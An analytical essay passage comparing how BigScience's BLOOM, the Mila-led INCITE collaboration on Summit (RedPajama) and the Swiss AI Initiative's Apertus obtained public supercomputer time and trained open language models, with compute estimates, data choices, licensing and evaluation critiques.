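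By the rule of six, that budget fixes the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a larger model must be trained on less text. The group trained a series of small models to see how performance improved with size. The trend, which agreed with the best-known research at the time, suggested 392 billion parameters and only 165 billion tokens. That would have left too little text in the rarer languages, so the group aimed for 300 to 400 billion tokens, which meant a model of roughly 160 to 200 billion parameters. They then timed 20 possible designs on the machine and chose one with 176 billion parameters in 70 layers, which ran 3% faster than a deeper design that was slightly better in theory.

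For the finer choices, the group trained models with 1.3 billion parameters, changing one thing at a time, and compared them on 27 tasks using EleutherAI's testing software. One comparison covered methods for keeping track of word order, including ALiBi, which BLOOM uses and which gives less weight to words the further away they are. Models scored 43.7% with ALiBi and 41.7% with the usual approach, while random guessing would score 33.3%.

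Results from such small models may not apply to one more than a hundred times larger. The *BLOOM* paper acknowledges this, citing later research that found models behave differently above about 6.7 billion parameters.

Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* calls the project's full-size trial run "a complete failure". Engineers spent several months trying to train a 104-billion-parameter model on V100s, using a number format that cannot represent values above about 65,000. The team suspected that this limit repeatedly made training unstable. The A100s supported a less precise format with a far larger range, and the problem went away.

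The failed model used more than 60% as much electricity as BLOOM. A project with only enough computing time for one final run could not have learned from such a failure. To keep the 104-billion-parameter model stable, the team had added a step that rescales the model's internal values. They kept this step in BLOOM as a precaution, although their small-scale tests showed that it lowered a model's score from 43.5% to 42.2%. The new number format may have made it unnecessary.

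### The training run and the people who ran it

BigScience started training BLOOM on 11 March 2022 and let the public follow the run online. The run used 384 A100s and lasted about 3.5 months by most accounts, though Luccioni and colleagues give 118 days. BigScience trained the model on 366 billion tokens, which works out to 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, several times the compute used for GPT-NeoX-20B and 23% more than for GPT-3. At the long-reservation cloud price of $1.90 per GPU-hour, the final run would have cost about $2.1 million.

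GENCI reports that each chip ran at 156 trillion operations per second, half of the A100's peak. That figure includes calculations the chips did twice to save memory. If we count only the operations in the rule of six, each chip averaged about 99 trillion per second, or 32% of the peak.

The usual figure for the electricity used to train BLOOM, 433 MWh, is an estimate. Luccioni and colleagues multiplied the GPU-hours by 400 watts, the chip's maximum power rating. They also measured the A100 section of Jean Zay during training. It drew 200 kilowatts, including cooling, networking and the power that servers use when idle, which comes to about 565 MWh over the whole run. Emissions were low either way because France gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Meta's OPT, a model of almost the same size, used less electricity to train but caused nearly three times the emissions.

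The run went smoothly. One or two GPUs failed each week, but spare servers took over automatically, and the team saved a copy of the model every three hours. A software bug and full disks caused stoppages of five to ten hours.

Company engineers did much of the work behind the training. Hugging Face says it assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to it, from planning to completion, and paid for all the infrastructure other than Jean Zay. CNRS News also credits Hugging Face with "a significant part of the engineering". The training software combined Microsoft's DeepSpeed with Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Microsoft's developers spent many weeks on the project's needs, and Nvidia's developers gave advice. IDRIS staff looked after the machine, and volunteers in the engineering group also helped.

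Calling BLOOM the work of a thousand volunteers is therefore misleading about the training. Volunteers had much more influence over the data, the prompts and the rules. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model. The project would have needed only the design and engineering groups and someone to filter an existing collection such as OSCAR.

### Too many parameters for the text

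In the month training began, the AI company DeepMind published a paper on Chinchilla, a model it had built to test a new answer to the question Le Scao and colleagues had faced. The paper found that, for a given amount of compute, developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The best results came from roughly 20 tokens per parameter, while BLOOM was trained on about two.

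Le Scao and colleagues added the new recommendation to their own paper. These are the three designs for roughly the same budget, with the number of 80-gigabyte A100s needed just to hold each model in memory at two bytes per parameter:

| Design | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | A100s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier scaling trend | 392 billion | 165 billion | 0.4 | 10 |
| BLOOM as trained | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2 | 5 |
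| Chinchilla recommendation | 50 billion | 1 trillion | 20 | 2 |

If the Chinchilla result holds for multilingual text, BigScience could have made a better model with the same computation by training a smaller one on more text. BLOOM's size also makes it more expensive to run, because each word it produces takes about three and a half times the computation that a 50-billion-parameter model would need. Luccioni and colleagues ran a public BLOOM service on 16 of the smaller, 40-gigabyte A100s. The academics surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues typically had access to fewer GPUs than that, so many of the researchers BigScience wanted to help could not run its main model on their own machines. BigScience did release five smaller versions, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters.

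BigScience had a fair excuse for training BLOOM on so little text. ROOTS held only about 341 billion tokens, and Le Scao and colleagues doubted they could have found a trillion tokens of good multilingual text. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass through ROOTS would have suited a model of only 17 billion parameters, and training it would have used less than a tenth of the compute budget. The team could have trained a 50-billion-parameter model on three passes instead, and GPT-NeoX-20B had still been improving after its first pass through the Pile. But by then the design was fixed and training had started. BigScience responded by training BLOOM on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text.

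Le Scao and colleagues also found a reason to prefer a large model. When they trained small multilingual models, those with under a billion parameters got worse at Malayalam, Odia and Telugu towards the end of training, apparently because the bigger languages crowded them out. The largest model they tried kept improving in every language, but it had only 6 billion parameters, so a 50-billion-parameter BLOOM would probably have avoided the problem too.

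### How good BLOOM was

The *BLOOM* paper says the model performs competitively on a wide range of benchmarks, and better after fine-tuning. This is BigScience's own assessment, but participants wrote several prompts for each task before the model came out and did not adjust them to improve its scores. The results should therefore be close to what a new user would get.

The project's earlier experiments gave reason to expect weaknesses in English. Le Scao and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on the same amount of text, one only in English and one in 13 languages. On English tasks, the multilingual model scored 38.6% and the English one 41.7%. Guessing would score 33.3%, so the multilingual model's margin over chance was more than a third smaller. CNRS told the public that mixing languages "often yields better results than monolingual models", which may be true for languages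 with little text, but the project had found the opposite for English.

The same trade-off applied to BLOOM. If its training tokens were split among languages in roughly the same proportions as the text in ROOTS, it was trained on about 110 billion tokens of English, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens that were mostly English.

Data quality also mattered. A 13-billion-parameter model the team trained on OSCAR's English text scored 47.1%, below the 49.3% of an OpenAI model they believed was half its size. They attributed the gap to OSCAR, and when they built ROOTS they used a better version of it that had since become available.

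After pretraining, BigScience fine-tuned BLOOM to follow instructions, creating BLOOMZ. This built on T0, a smaller model the workshop trained in 2021. VentureBeat (2022) reports that T0 used both Jean Zay and credits from the TPU Research Cloud, the Google programme that had lent chips to EleutherAI. Participants had written more than 2,000 prompts for T0 at a series of events, and BigScience extended the collection to 46 languages. It used these prompts, which covered tasks such as translation, summarisation and answering questions, to train the model to do what users ask. This makes a model more useful but is only part of alignment, and BigScience relied on legal measures to protect against misuse.

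### The Responsible AI Licence

BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022 under a new Responsible AI Licence. Anyone may download, change and use the model free of charge, provided they respect 13 restrictions on harmful uses. The restrictions also apply to models derived from BLOOM, including those trained to imitate its outputs. The source code has an ordinary open-source licence without these restrictions. BLOOM's weights do not qualify as open source, because the usual definition requires permission for every kind of use.

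It is disputable whether anyone could enforce the restrictions. A licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid, but it is not settled whether copyright protects a model's parameters, because a machine computed them. The terms might still bind people as a contract, but mainly those who had agreed to them. It is also unclear who would sue, since BigScience never became a legal entity. Somebody who runs BLOOM privately for a forbidden purpose is also unlikely to be noticed.

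A licence can still influence people without a lawsuit. Akiki and colleagues found that some companies' legal departments made it difficult for employees to join even an informal project like BigScience, and such companies would presumably read a list of forbidden uses carefully. A website that hosts models can also cite the terms when it removes one. I think the licence is therefore useful against careless or reputable users, but it does almost nothing to stop people determined to misuse the model. The data filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested at EleutherAI is meant to address that group.

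### Who took part and who was missing

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience, but Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions to the released work from only 365. They mapped where 308 of those contributors lived and counted 38 countries. GENCI's statement that the project brought together 1,200 researchers from 38 countries combines the number of people who registered with the number of countries where the 308 contributors lived.

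The largest group of participants lived in the United States. Akiki and colleagues name three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana, although nearly half of BLOOM's languages are African. These are countries of residence, so they leave out African researchers living elsewhere. The organisers wanted to avoid what they call "helicopter research", in which a few distant institutions build resources for a language and keep control of them. They approached local organisations, libraries and universities while the goals were still open, and tried to recruit chairs from varied backgrounds. They also let participants collect language resources for their own purposes, even if BLOOM would never use them.

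At the end of the project, the organisers surveyed participants, and 24 replied, 2% of those who had registered. People who had left were probably less likely to answer, so the results are only suggestive. Most respondents were computer scientists, some also trained in fields such as linguistics or law, and they mostly worked with other computer scientists. They liked the project's openness and rated communication highly within their groups but much lower between groups. They also found it hard to join late and criticised the dominance of English. For a future project they wanted more steering and funding, and almost 70% said they would take part in one.

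Money probably affected who was missing more than the survey can show. BigScience had computing time worth millions of dollars, but it had no legal entity and so could not pay contributors or cover expenses such as data licence fees. Most respondents had joined without pay. That was easier for people whose employers let them spend work time on the project, or who expected it to help their careers, than for a translator or a community organiser. EleutherAI had run into the same problem and became a non-profit institute. BigScience's organisers also considered founding an organisation, but decided it would take too long and that formal membership would make it harder for company employees to join.

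The organised work ended with a final meeting on 27 May 2022, about six weeks before BLOOM came out. By later that year, the project had produced at least 16 papers besides those on ROOTS and BLOOM. Participants went on to start BigCode, which applies the same approach to models that write code, and BigLAM, which works with the collections of libraries, archives and museums. Another group obtained European Commission funding for models that combine speech and text.

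## The Summit collaboration: Mila, EleutherAI, LAION and a US government allocation

In June 2022 Irina Rish, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the Montreal AI research institute Mila, applied with partners including EleutherAI and LAION to train models on Summit. Summit was a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. BigScience had the support of Jean Zay's managers before it applied for computing time, whereas Rish had to win hers from a foreign government, in competition with proposals on supernovae, gas turbines and landing on Mars. The project's page, *Scalable Foundation Models for Transferrable Generalist AI*, gives the ultimate goal as moving AI from narrow systems to general ones "while ensuring AI Safety and alignment with human values", a larger aim than either EleutherAI or BigScience had started with.

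### Who brought what

The six partners in the original proposal were the Université de Montréal, the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, LAION, EleutherAI, the Tokyo Institute of Technology and IBM Research. Rish led it, with co-investigators Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Jenia Jitsev, who worked for both Jülich and LAION. Biderman was also a master's student at the time, according to India Education Diary's *Université de Montréal’s Professor bags a big U.S. prize honour*.

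EleutherAI supplied the training software it had written for GPT-NeoX-20B, the model design it had used for Pythia, and its testing software. Quentin Anthony, who belonged to both EleutherAI and Mila, adapted the training software to Summit. Jülich and LAION knew how public supercomputing centres work because they had already trained OpenCLIP at one.

It is less clear what IBM and the Tokyo Institute of Technology contributed. In *INCITE 2023 Award*, Biderman thanks Guillermo Cecchi of IBM Research, Rio Yokota of Tokyo Tech and Sergey Panitkin of Stability AI, the company that supplied the compute for Pythia. Rish's laboratory, the CERC-AAI Lab, lists the work it did with the award in *Projects*, but none of the three appears in the teams there. IBM had built Summit, and Rish had spent 20 years in its research division, which may explain the connection to IBM.

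Three more partners joined in 2023: the company Ontocord, a data systems group at ETH Zurich, and Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. They were already working with Together AI, which sells cloud computing for AI, on an open copy of the training data behind Meta's LLaMA models. Meta published LLaMA in February 2023, eight months after Rish's group applied, so the collaboration's best-known models can't have been in its original plan.

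### How INCITE awards time

The US Department of Energy runs some of the world's largest supercomputers for open research, at Oak Ridge and at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. It gives out up to 60% of their time through a programme called INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). Researchers anywhere in the world may apply, including those at companies. Under the programme's policy, applicants need no American partner or funding from the department, and their citizenship doesn't matter (INCITE, 2023). A professor in Canada could therefore lead a project with partners in Germany and Japan.

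Applications open in April and close in June. Panels of scientists rank the proposals on research merit, team quality and whether the requested hours are reasonable. Computing experts, including staff from both centres, check that each team's software can use a very large machine well. Good software can't make up for weak science, but a promising team whose software isn't ready may get a small preliminary award. The centres' directors and managers then choose the winners and can grant fewer hours than requested. Strong proposals include measurements from the machine itself or a similar one, and teams can request a little computing time in advance to make them.

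Winners get access in January. An award lasts one to three years, but applicants must make an exceptional case for more than one year. INCITE reviews multi-year projects annually and has declined to renew some because they had changed direction. Rish's group had a 12-month award, so it could start work on RedPajama without facing such a review.

Historically, a quarter to a third of new proposals have succeeded. The success rate appears higher in the 2023 round. Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 56 projects* (2022) reports 97 proposals for 56 awards, though the awards include renewals. Rish was the only winner based in Canada.

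INCITE awarded Rish's project 990,000 node-hours on Summit, almost as much as the one million it awarded a study of how fluids mix (INCITE, 2024). Several other projects in that round also received time on Frontier, a new machine nearly ten times as powerful as Summit that INCITE was offering for the first time, but Rish's group did not.

### What the hours were worth

Each Summit node is one server with six V100s, so the award came to 5.94 million V100-hours, about 2.5% of what the machine's 4,608 nodes could deliver in a year.

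To convert this to FLOP, suppose that a V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and that training runs at 30% of the peak, slightly below the 32% that BigScience managed with BLOOM. Then:

- 5,940,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP
- 8.0 × 10²³ ÷ (6 × 70 billion parameters) ≈ 1.9 trillion tokens

On these assumptions, the group had twice the compute used for BLOOM's final training run, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.9 trillion tokens. The same work would take about 2.4 million A100 GPU-hours, costing $4.5 million at the cloud price for long reservations of $1.90 per hour.

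The largest models the group reports training had 9 billion parameters. Summit's age probably had something to do with that.

### Training on Summit

Meta had described LLaMA's training data in a paper but had not released the data, and LLaMA's licence prohibited commercial use. Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, saw the many projects already building on LLaMA as a sign of strong demand for a fully open alternative. RedPajama's partners set out to make one, starting with the data.

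Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) explain in *RedPajama* that Meta's paper described each source of text in about a paragraph, and didn't specify which copies of the Common Crawl web archive Meta had used or how it had trained the program that picked out good pages. The team chose five copies and trained its own program to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites. The finished collection held about 1.2 trillion tokens, nearly three quarters of them from Common Crawl. The rest came from another filtered web collection, computer code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites. The team later removed one set of books because of copyright problems.

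Summit was built for other work, and its main processors were IBM Power9 chips, which use a different instruction set from most computers. PyTorch, the standard software library for training models, no longer came in a ready-made version for these chips. To train on this data, the team had to compile PyTorch from scratch and build its own training tools around it.

The V100s caused a more serious problem, which BigScience had also encountered in its 104-billion-parameter trial. BigScience solved it for BLOOM by using the bfloat16 number format on A100s, but V100s don't support bfloat16, so the Summit team had to use the older FP16. To keep very small values from rounding to zero, the team used loss scaling, a standard technique in which the software multiplies the model's error by a large factor before calculating the changes to each parameter, then divides the factor out again.

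It also had to lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, to 0.00016 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.00012 for the 7-billion one. Smaller steps make training more stable, but the model may learn less from the same amount of text.

Summit's network was slow for AI training, and other projects were using the machine at the same time. The team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 512 servers, a ninth of the machine, with 3,072 GPUs. The 3-billion-parameter model used half as many.

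Having six GPUs per server was also awkward, because model dimensions usually divide more easily by four or eight. The team split the layers of the larger model into 12 consecutive stages and shared the work of each stage between two GPUs, so one copy of the model occupied 24 GPUs. Together, 128 copies running side by side processed 4 million tokens per step, or a little over 30,000 per copy. Using more GPUs would have required processing more text per step, and the team found in tests that this would make the model learn less well.

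The dates suggest that training went much more slowly than the 30% assumption implies. At 30% of peak speed, 3,072 V100s would take three and a half days to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 billion tokens. RedPajama's partners announced the dataset on 17 April 2023, and the model had reached 800 billion tokens by 5 May. If training began with the announcement and never paused, the GPUs averaged less than 6% of their peak speed. More likely, training paused for part of those 18 days while the job was queued or a fault was being fixed, and idle time may not have counted against the award.

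The whole award might therefore have provided between 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, at the slower pace, and 8.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The lower figure is less than half the compute used in BLOOM's final training run.

### How the RedPajama models performed

The 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 800 billion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter model on just over a trillion. (CERC-AAI Lab gives a trillion for both, but Together AI and Weber et al. both give 800 billion for the smaller model.) By the rule of six, the two runs together took about 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than GPT-NeoX-20B.

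Together AI's *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (2023) compares the smaller model with others on HELM, a collection of language tests from Stanford. The scores are averages over 16 tasks:

| Model | Training tokens | HELM score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 420 billion | 0.357 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 300 billion | 0.377 |
| RedPajama-INCITE, 3 billion | 800 billion | 0.406 |
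| The same, trained to follow instructions | 800 billion, then fine-tuning | 0.453 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 1 trillion | 0.465 |

The new model used Pythia's design, so its lead over Pythia must come mostly from the training text. Together AI presents the lead as evidence that the larger dataset helps. But the model was trained on more than two and a half times as much text as Pythia, so the scores can't show whether RedPajama's text is better per token than the Pile's.

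The 7-billion-parameter model already scored below its competitors when it came out on 6 June. Together AI's *RedPajama 7B now available* (2023) puts it 4 points below LLaMA on HELM and 1.3 points below both Falcon, from a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, and MPT, from the American company MosaicML. MosaicML had used the project's own RedPajama dataset to train MPT. In July, Meta released Llama 2 and allowed most companies to use it commercially, which removed one of the main reasons for wanting a substitute for LLaMA.

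Weber and colleagues suspect that the gap with LLaMA comes from the FP16 format, which forced the lower learning rate, and from differences between their data and Meta's. They did not train a second model in another format to check. They found that their model fell behind only on tasks that compare the probabilities it assigns to right and wrong answers, and did about as well as the others when it had to write the answer out. A model that had learned less should arguably do worse on both kinds of task, so the FP16 explanation is plausible but incomplete.

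The team's claims about its rankings rest mainly on the fine-tuned versions. CERC-AAI Lab says the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model was the best of its size when it came out. Together AI called its instruction-following version the highest-scoring open model on HELM, and Weber and colleagues report that it beat similar models by 2 to 8 points. The team trained it partly on the prompts that BigScience's volunteers wrote for T0, so that it would do well on tasks shown with a few examples, which is how HELM tests models. Together AI first removed 137 of the 1,069 training tasks and another 5.2 million examples because they overlapped with the tests. Overlap therefore probably did not inflate the score, but LLaMA was not tuned for such tasks, so comparing the two models does little to show which had the better pretraining.

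CERC-AAI Lab also says that the 3-billion-parameter model had remained the best of its size since its release. That claim is more plausible for 2023, when few developers were training models that small. Thousands of people downloaded the model each month, it could run on a five-year-old gaming card, and developers got it working on iPhones. The European Open Source AI Index's *RedPajama* puts the larger model's chat version in the "Limited" performance class.

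When the award was announced, Rish said it would help show "that universities and open source communities can compete in this field". The 3-billion-parameter model was competitive for a while, but the 7-billion-parameter model was not. The dataset was more successful than either model. Snowflake and Salesforce used it for their own language models, and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used it for its OLMo models.

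### Adding new data to an old model

The collaboration's other large experiment, in August and September 2023, addressed how to update a language model with information that wasn't in its training text, a problem that matters to any group with a one-year allocation. Developers have often trained a new model from scratch on the old and new text together. Continuing to train the old model would take less compute, but it tends to go wrong in one of two ways.

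The reason is the learning rate, which developers normally raise at the start of training ("warming up") and then lower steadily so that the model settles. By the end the rate is very low, and a model that continues at that rate learns little from new text. If developers raise the rate again ("re-warming"), the model learns faster but also forgets some of what it knew. The researchers tested raising the rate and then lowering it a second time. They also tested replay, which means mixing some of the old text in with the new to reduce forgetting.

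Kshitij Gupta, Benjamin Thérien, Adam Ibrahim and colleagues trained models of about 410 million and 9 billion parameters. The old text was 300 billion tokens from the Pile, and the new text was 300 billion from SlimPajama, a cleaned version of the RedPajama data. They trained three of the 9-billion-parameter models on the Pile, SlimPajama and a mixture of the two, respectively. The model trained on the mixture shows what a developer would get by retraining from scratch on all the text.

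At about six FLOP per parameter per token, training a 9-billion-parameter model on all 600 billion tokens takes 3.2 × 10²² FLOP. Continuing from the Pile model takes half of that, plus the compute for the replayed text. The saving grows with each later update, because the developer never has to train on all the older text again.

According to CERC-AAI Lab, re-warming and then lowering the learning rate improved the models on the new data while limiting how much they forgot. The lab also says continued training could beat models built for a particular task. The first result matters more to groups like this one, because a university that wins supercomputer time once could train and publish a model that another group could then improve with a smaller award.

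However, this was a fairly easy test, because the Pile and SlimPajama are both mostly English and draw on many of the same kinds of source, including web pages, code and scientific papers. Moving a model to a new language would make it much harder to preserve what it had already learned.

If the mixture contained all 600 billion tokens, training the three 9-billion-parameter models took about 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. Adding the RedPajama models brings the total to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That would be 15% of the award if training ran at 30% of peak speed, or about 80% at the slow pace the RedPajama dates suggest.

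### Robin and Lag-Llama

The proposal had promised models that work with more than text, and the team built Robin, a set of vision-language models that take a picture and some text and reply in text. Each one joins an existing image model, such as CLIP, which turns the picture into numbers, to an existing language model, such as Pythia or Mistral, which uses those numbers along with the words. The researchers tried different combinations to see which worked well. Combining existing models needs far less compute than training everything from scratch, and it let a university team use Mistral, a company's open model, instead of competing with it.

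Lag-Llama predicts how a series of measurements, such as electricity demand or road traffic, will continue. Forecasters usually fit a separate model to each series. Its developers trained one model on many series so that it could forecast series it had not seen before. The name refers to lags, the earlier values it uses to predict the next one. The team calls it the first open-source foundation model for forecasting time series.

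Rish's laboratory also presented Hi-NOLIN, a Hindi-English language model from Nolano.ai, a company she ran with two other researchers. The team calls this model a first as well. CERC-AAI Lab gives no test scores for Robin, Lag-Llama or Hi-NOLIN in its summary of the projects.

### The safety aim and the safety work

Safety and alignment appear in the first sentence of the project's goals, but the research plan that follows includes no specific safety experiment. The plan covers new types of data, continual learning, how performance grows with model size, and uses in healthcare and brain imaging.

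The closest work was on vision-language models. Alexis Roger, Esma Aïmeur and Rish presented *Towards Ethical Multimodal Systems* at a workshop on AI and moral philosophy in December 2023. An earlier paper describes an attempt to align MAGMA, a vision-language model, using a few examples and some fine-tuning. That paper began as a presentation for Rish's course in early 2022, before the group had applied for Summit. CERC-AAI Lab lists both papers under a project on aligning vision-language models, but has not yet added a project summary.

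Two workshop-scale efforts, one of them older than the award, are very little to set against an aim of making general AI safe.

The chat version of the 7-billion-parameter RedPajama model was trained on open collections of instructions and conversations, which made it more helpful. Together AI's June announcement includes benchmark scores and sample answers but no test of how the model responds to harmful requests. This probably did little damage because the models were small in 2023, but it shows that the largest runs were far from the aim that had helped to justify them.

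The project's open release can help other people's safety research. The team published the 7-billion-parameter model with its data, its code and ten checkpoints saved during training, though Pythia offered many more checkpoints and was the better tool for this purpose. Continual pretraining that takes little compute could also help safety researchers study how a model changes when it learns from new text.

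INCITE gave the group little reason to do more on safety. Its reviewers consider scientific merit, the team, the method and whether the software is ready, and its published criteria don't include the safety of an AI model. A safety goal with no experiment attached was therefore easy to drop when RedPajama came along, which was more urgent because companies were releasing new models every few weeks.

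### After the award

The award ended at the end of 2023. Summit kept running into 2024, when a researcher used it to model water quality in lakes (Virginia Tech, 2024). But INCITE had already left it off the list of machines for 2024, which offered Frontier and two Argonne systems.

The CERC-AAI Lab thanks Oak Ridge for access to both Summit and the newer Frontier. Frontier uses AMD chips instead of Nvidia ones, so a team moving there from Summit has to adapt its software again. Much of Anthony's work on Summit's unusual processors could not be used elsewhere.

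Together AI had planned to follow RedPajama with another run in a better number format and to explore larger models, but the work that followed mainly produced data. The second RedPajama dataset contains over 100 trillion tokens of raw web text in five languages, with 46 automatic measures of quality for much of it, so developers can choose their own filters. Weber and colleagues tested those measures by training models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, smaller than either of the two models trained on Summit.

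The partners have since moved on to separate projects. EleutherAI has worked on data filtering and other safeguards, using compute from other donors. The latest events listed on CERC-AAI Lab's page about the collaboration are from December 2023. In March 2026, Mila, the institute to which Rish's group belongs, announced a partnership with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser (Mila, 2026). The two organisations present the partnership as a way to advance open-source AI and give countries more control over the AI they use. Their first joint project is about trust and usability, including private memory for AI agents.

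INCITE remains an option for a group that wants to try again, since it welcomes large AI projects and still accepts applicants from any country. Its 2026 call invited proposals for time on Frontier and on Aurora, Argonne's newest machine, with expected awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on each. Applications closed on 15 June, and INCITE expects to name the winners in November.

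## The Swiss AI Initiative and Apertus: universities with a national supercomputer

Rish's group had one year on another country's supercomputer, whose chips were already old. Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, have a modern supercomputer in their own country and receive a share of it every year. In December 2023 the two universities launched the Swiss AI Initiative, which trains its models on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. In September 2025 the universities and CSCS released Apertus, a fully open language model. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and took about 17 times as much compute to train as BLOOM.

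### Who pays and who gets the hours

CSCS initially gave the initiative more than 10 million GPU-hours, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The ETH Domain, a group of six federal research institutions that includes both universities, added 20 million Swiss francs. The telecommunications company Swisscom is also a partner. Most of the support, by value, is computing time. Nvidia's GH200, the main chip in Alps, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, a little over three times that of an A100. If an A100-hour costs $1.90 and price scales with peak speed, 10 million GH200-hours would cost about $60 million, well over twice the ETH Domain's contribution.

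It's less clear how much time the initiative gets each year. In July 2025, EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* put it at more than 20 million GPU-hours, while EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* gives 10 to 20 million for projects that apply through open calls. The larger figure may include the initiative's own core research. Twenty million GPU-hours is about a fifth of the 94 million that Alps could deliver in a year with its 10,752 GH200s. BigScience made a one-time request for a similar share of Jean Zay.

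EPFL says the Swiss AI Initiative includes more than 800 researchers at over ten Swiss academic institutions, but it does not name all the institutions. The contributors to Apertus came from ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS, the universities of Zurich and Bern, and three universities of applied sciences. A research institute in Austria and a Swiss law firm also contributed.

In the open calls, projects that need more than 500,000 GPU-hours apply in one of two rounds a year and get compute time for one year. The latest round opened on 3 August 2026 and closed on 14 September. Smaller projects can apply at any time and get six months. These can still use a lot of compute, because 500,000 GPU-hours at the speed Apertus ran is about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than BLOOM's final training run used.

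Researchers from Europe and beyond can apply if they have a Swiss partner. A large project needs at least one key participant from the ETH Domain, while a small project's partner can be at any Swiss academic institution. Every project must also aim to produce open results. INCITE, the American programme, has no such partner requirement, so a foreign group without Swiss contacts would find it easier to enter.

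### Training text and the right to opt out

The Apertus team trained both versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text is not in English. BigScience had chosen many of BLOOM's sources by hand and ended up with too little text. The Apertus team instead relied mainly on existing collections of web pages and tried to respect the page owners' wishes retroactively.

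A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. Many owners blocked AI crawlers only after older copies of their pages were already in public archives. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain how they applied these later restrictions to the older copies. They fetched the January 2025 version of robots.txt for the million English and million non-English web domains that supplied the most text. They then removed whatever those files blocked from all the pages collected between 2013 and 2024, which reduced the English tokens by about 8% and the non-English tokens by about 4%.

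The rule is stricter than the usual practice of checking only on the day of the crawl. But if the team could not find a site's file, it took that as consent and kept the text. Only a website's owner can opt out this way, so authors can't use it to exclude work that somebody else has posted.

EPFL says that respecting opt-outs causes virtually no loss of performance on everyday tasks, citing a study by the project's leaders. Complying with the licences of post-training data seemed to reduce performance more. The team fine-tuned an early copy of the smaller model on an open collection of instructions, with and without the parts whose licences were too restrictive. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the average score fell by 5.8%, but the two averages they give match the results of a single test in their table. The average across all 13 tests fell from 0.466 to 0.435, or nearly 7%.

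All of that fall comes from two versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. The other eleven tests average about 0.456 either way. The biggest drop, from 0.513 to 0.253, was on the version with stricter marking, so the model may have got worse at presenting its answers more than it lost knowledge. I therefore don't think this experiment shows that compliance generally lowers performance.

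The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and removed the 5% of documents that automatic classifiers rated most toxic in each of nine languages. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering works better for precise knowledge than for toxic language, which gives some reason to doubt the toxicity filtering. The Swiss filters did not target dangerous subjects such as weapons-related biology.

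### Keeping the model from reciting its text

Memorised text can break copyright law as well as expose personal details. To prevent memorisation, the team changed the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token, which training tries to reduce. Their version, called Goldfish loss, skips about one token in 50:

loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model assigns to the correct token xᵢ given the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that aren't skipped. Training doesn't teach the model to predict the skipped tokens in that passage. If it later starts to recite the passage, it can only guess the skipped tokens, and a wrong guess tends to lead it away from the original.

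The software chooses the gaps by hashing the 50 tokens before each position, so they fall in the same places whenever a passage appears. Otherwise, the model would learn from one copy what it missed in another.

As a test, the team planted passages from old books in the training text, some of them 128 times. They then gave the finished models the beginning of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap was about 0.18 regardless of how often a passage had appeared, the same as for passages that weren't planted. The team did not train a second 70-billion-parameter model without Goldfish loss, so it's hard to say how much the method contributed at that size.

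The method failed on 22 of 10,672 passages, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. These texts appear across the web with different line breaks. A single extra line break changes the hash and moves the gaps, so the model could learn the whole text by combining several copies. This is a serious weakness for copyright, because popular songs and news stories also circulate in slightly different copies.

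The team also planted examples for research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips text into the training data to change how a model behaves. It published these examples and the book passages, along with checkpoints and code. Outsiders can therefore study both problems in a 70-billion-parameter model whose training they can examine. Pythia allowed this only for models of up to 12 billion parameters.

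### Training on a machine built for everyone

Training the larger model took roughly three months of 2025, on 2,048 GPUs at first and up to 4,096 later. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, report a speed of about 723 tokens per second per GPU and a total of over 6 million GPU-hours. The two figures agree:

- 15 × 10¹² tokens ÷ 723 tokens per second ÷ 3,600 ≈ 5.8 million GPU-hours
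- 723 × 6 × 70 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 31% of a GH200's peak

BLOOM's training run reached 32% of its chips' peak throughput. Training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated at six FLOP per parameter per training token. The team's more detailed count is 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

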